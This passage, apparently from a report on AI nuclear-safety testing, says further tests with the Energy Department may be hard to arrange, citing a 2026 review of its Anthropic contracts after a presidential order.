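Further tests with the agency may be hard to arrange. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Few other organisations have both the knowledge to judge whether a nuclear question is dangerous and permission to use that knowledge.
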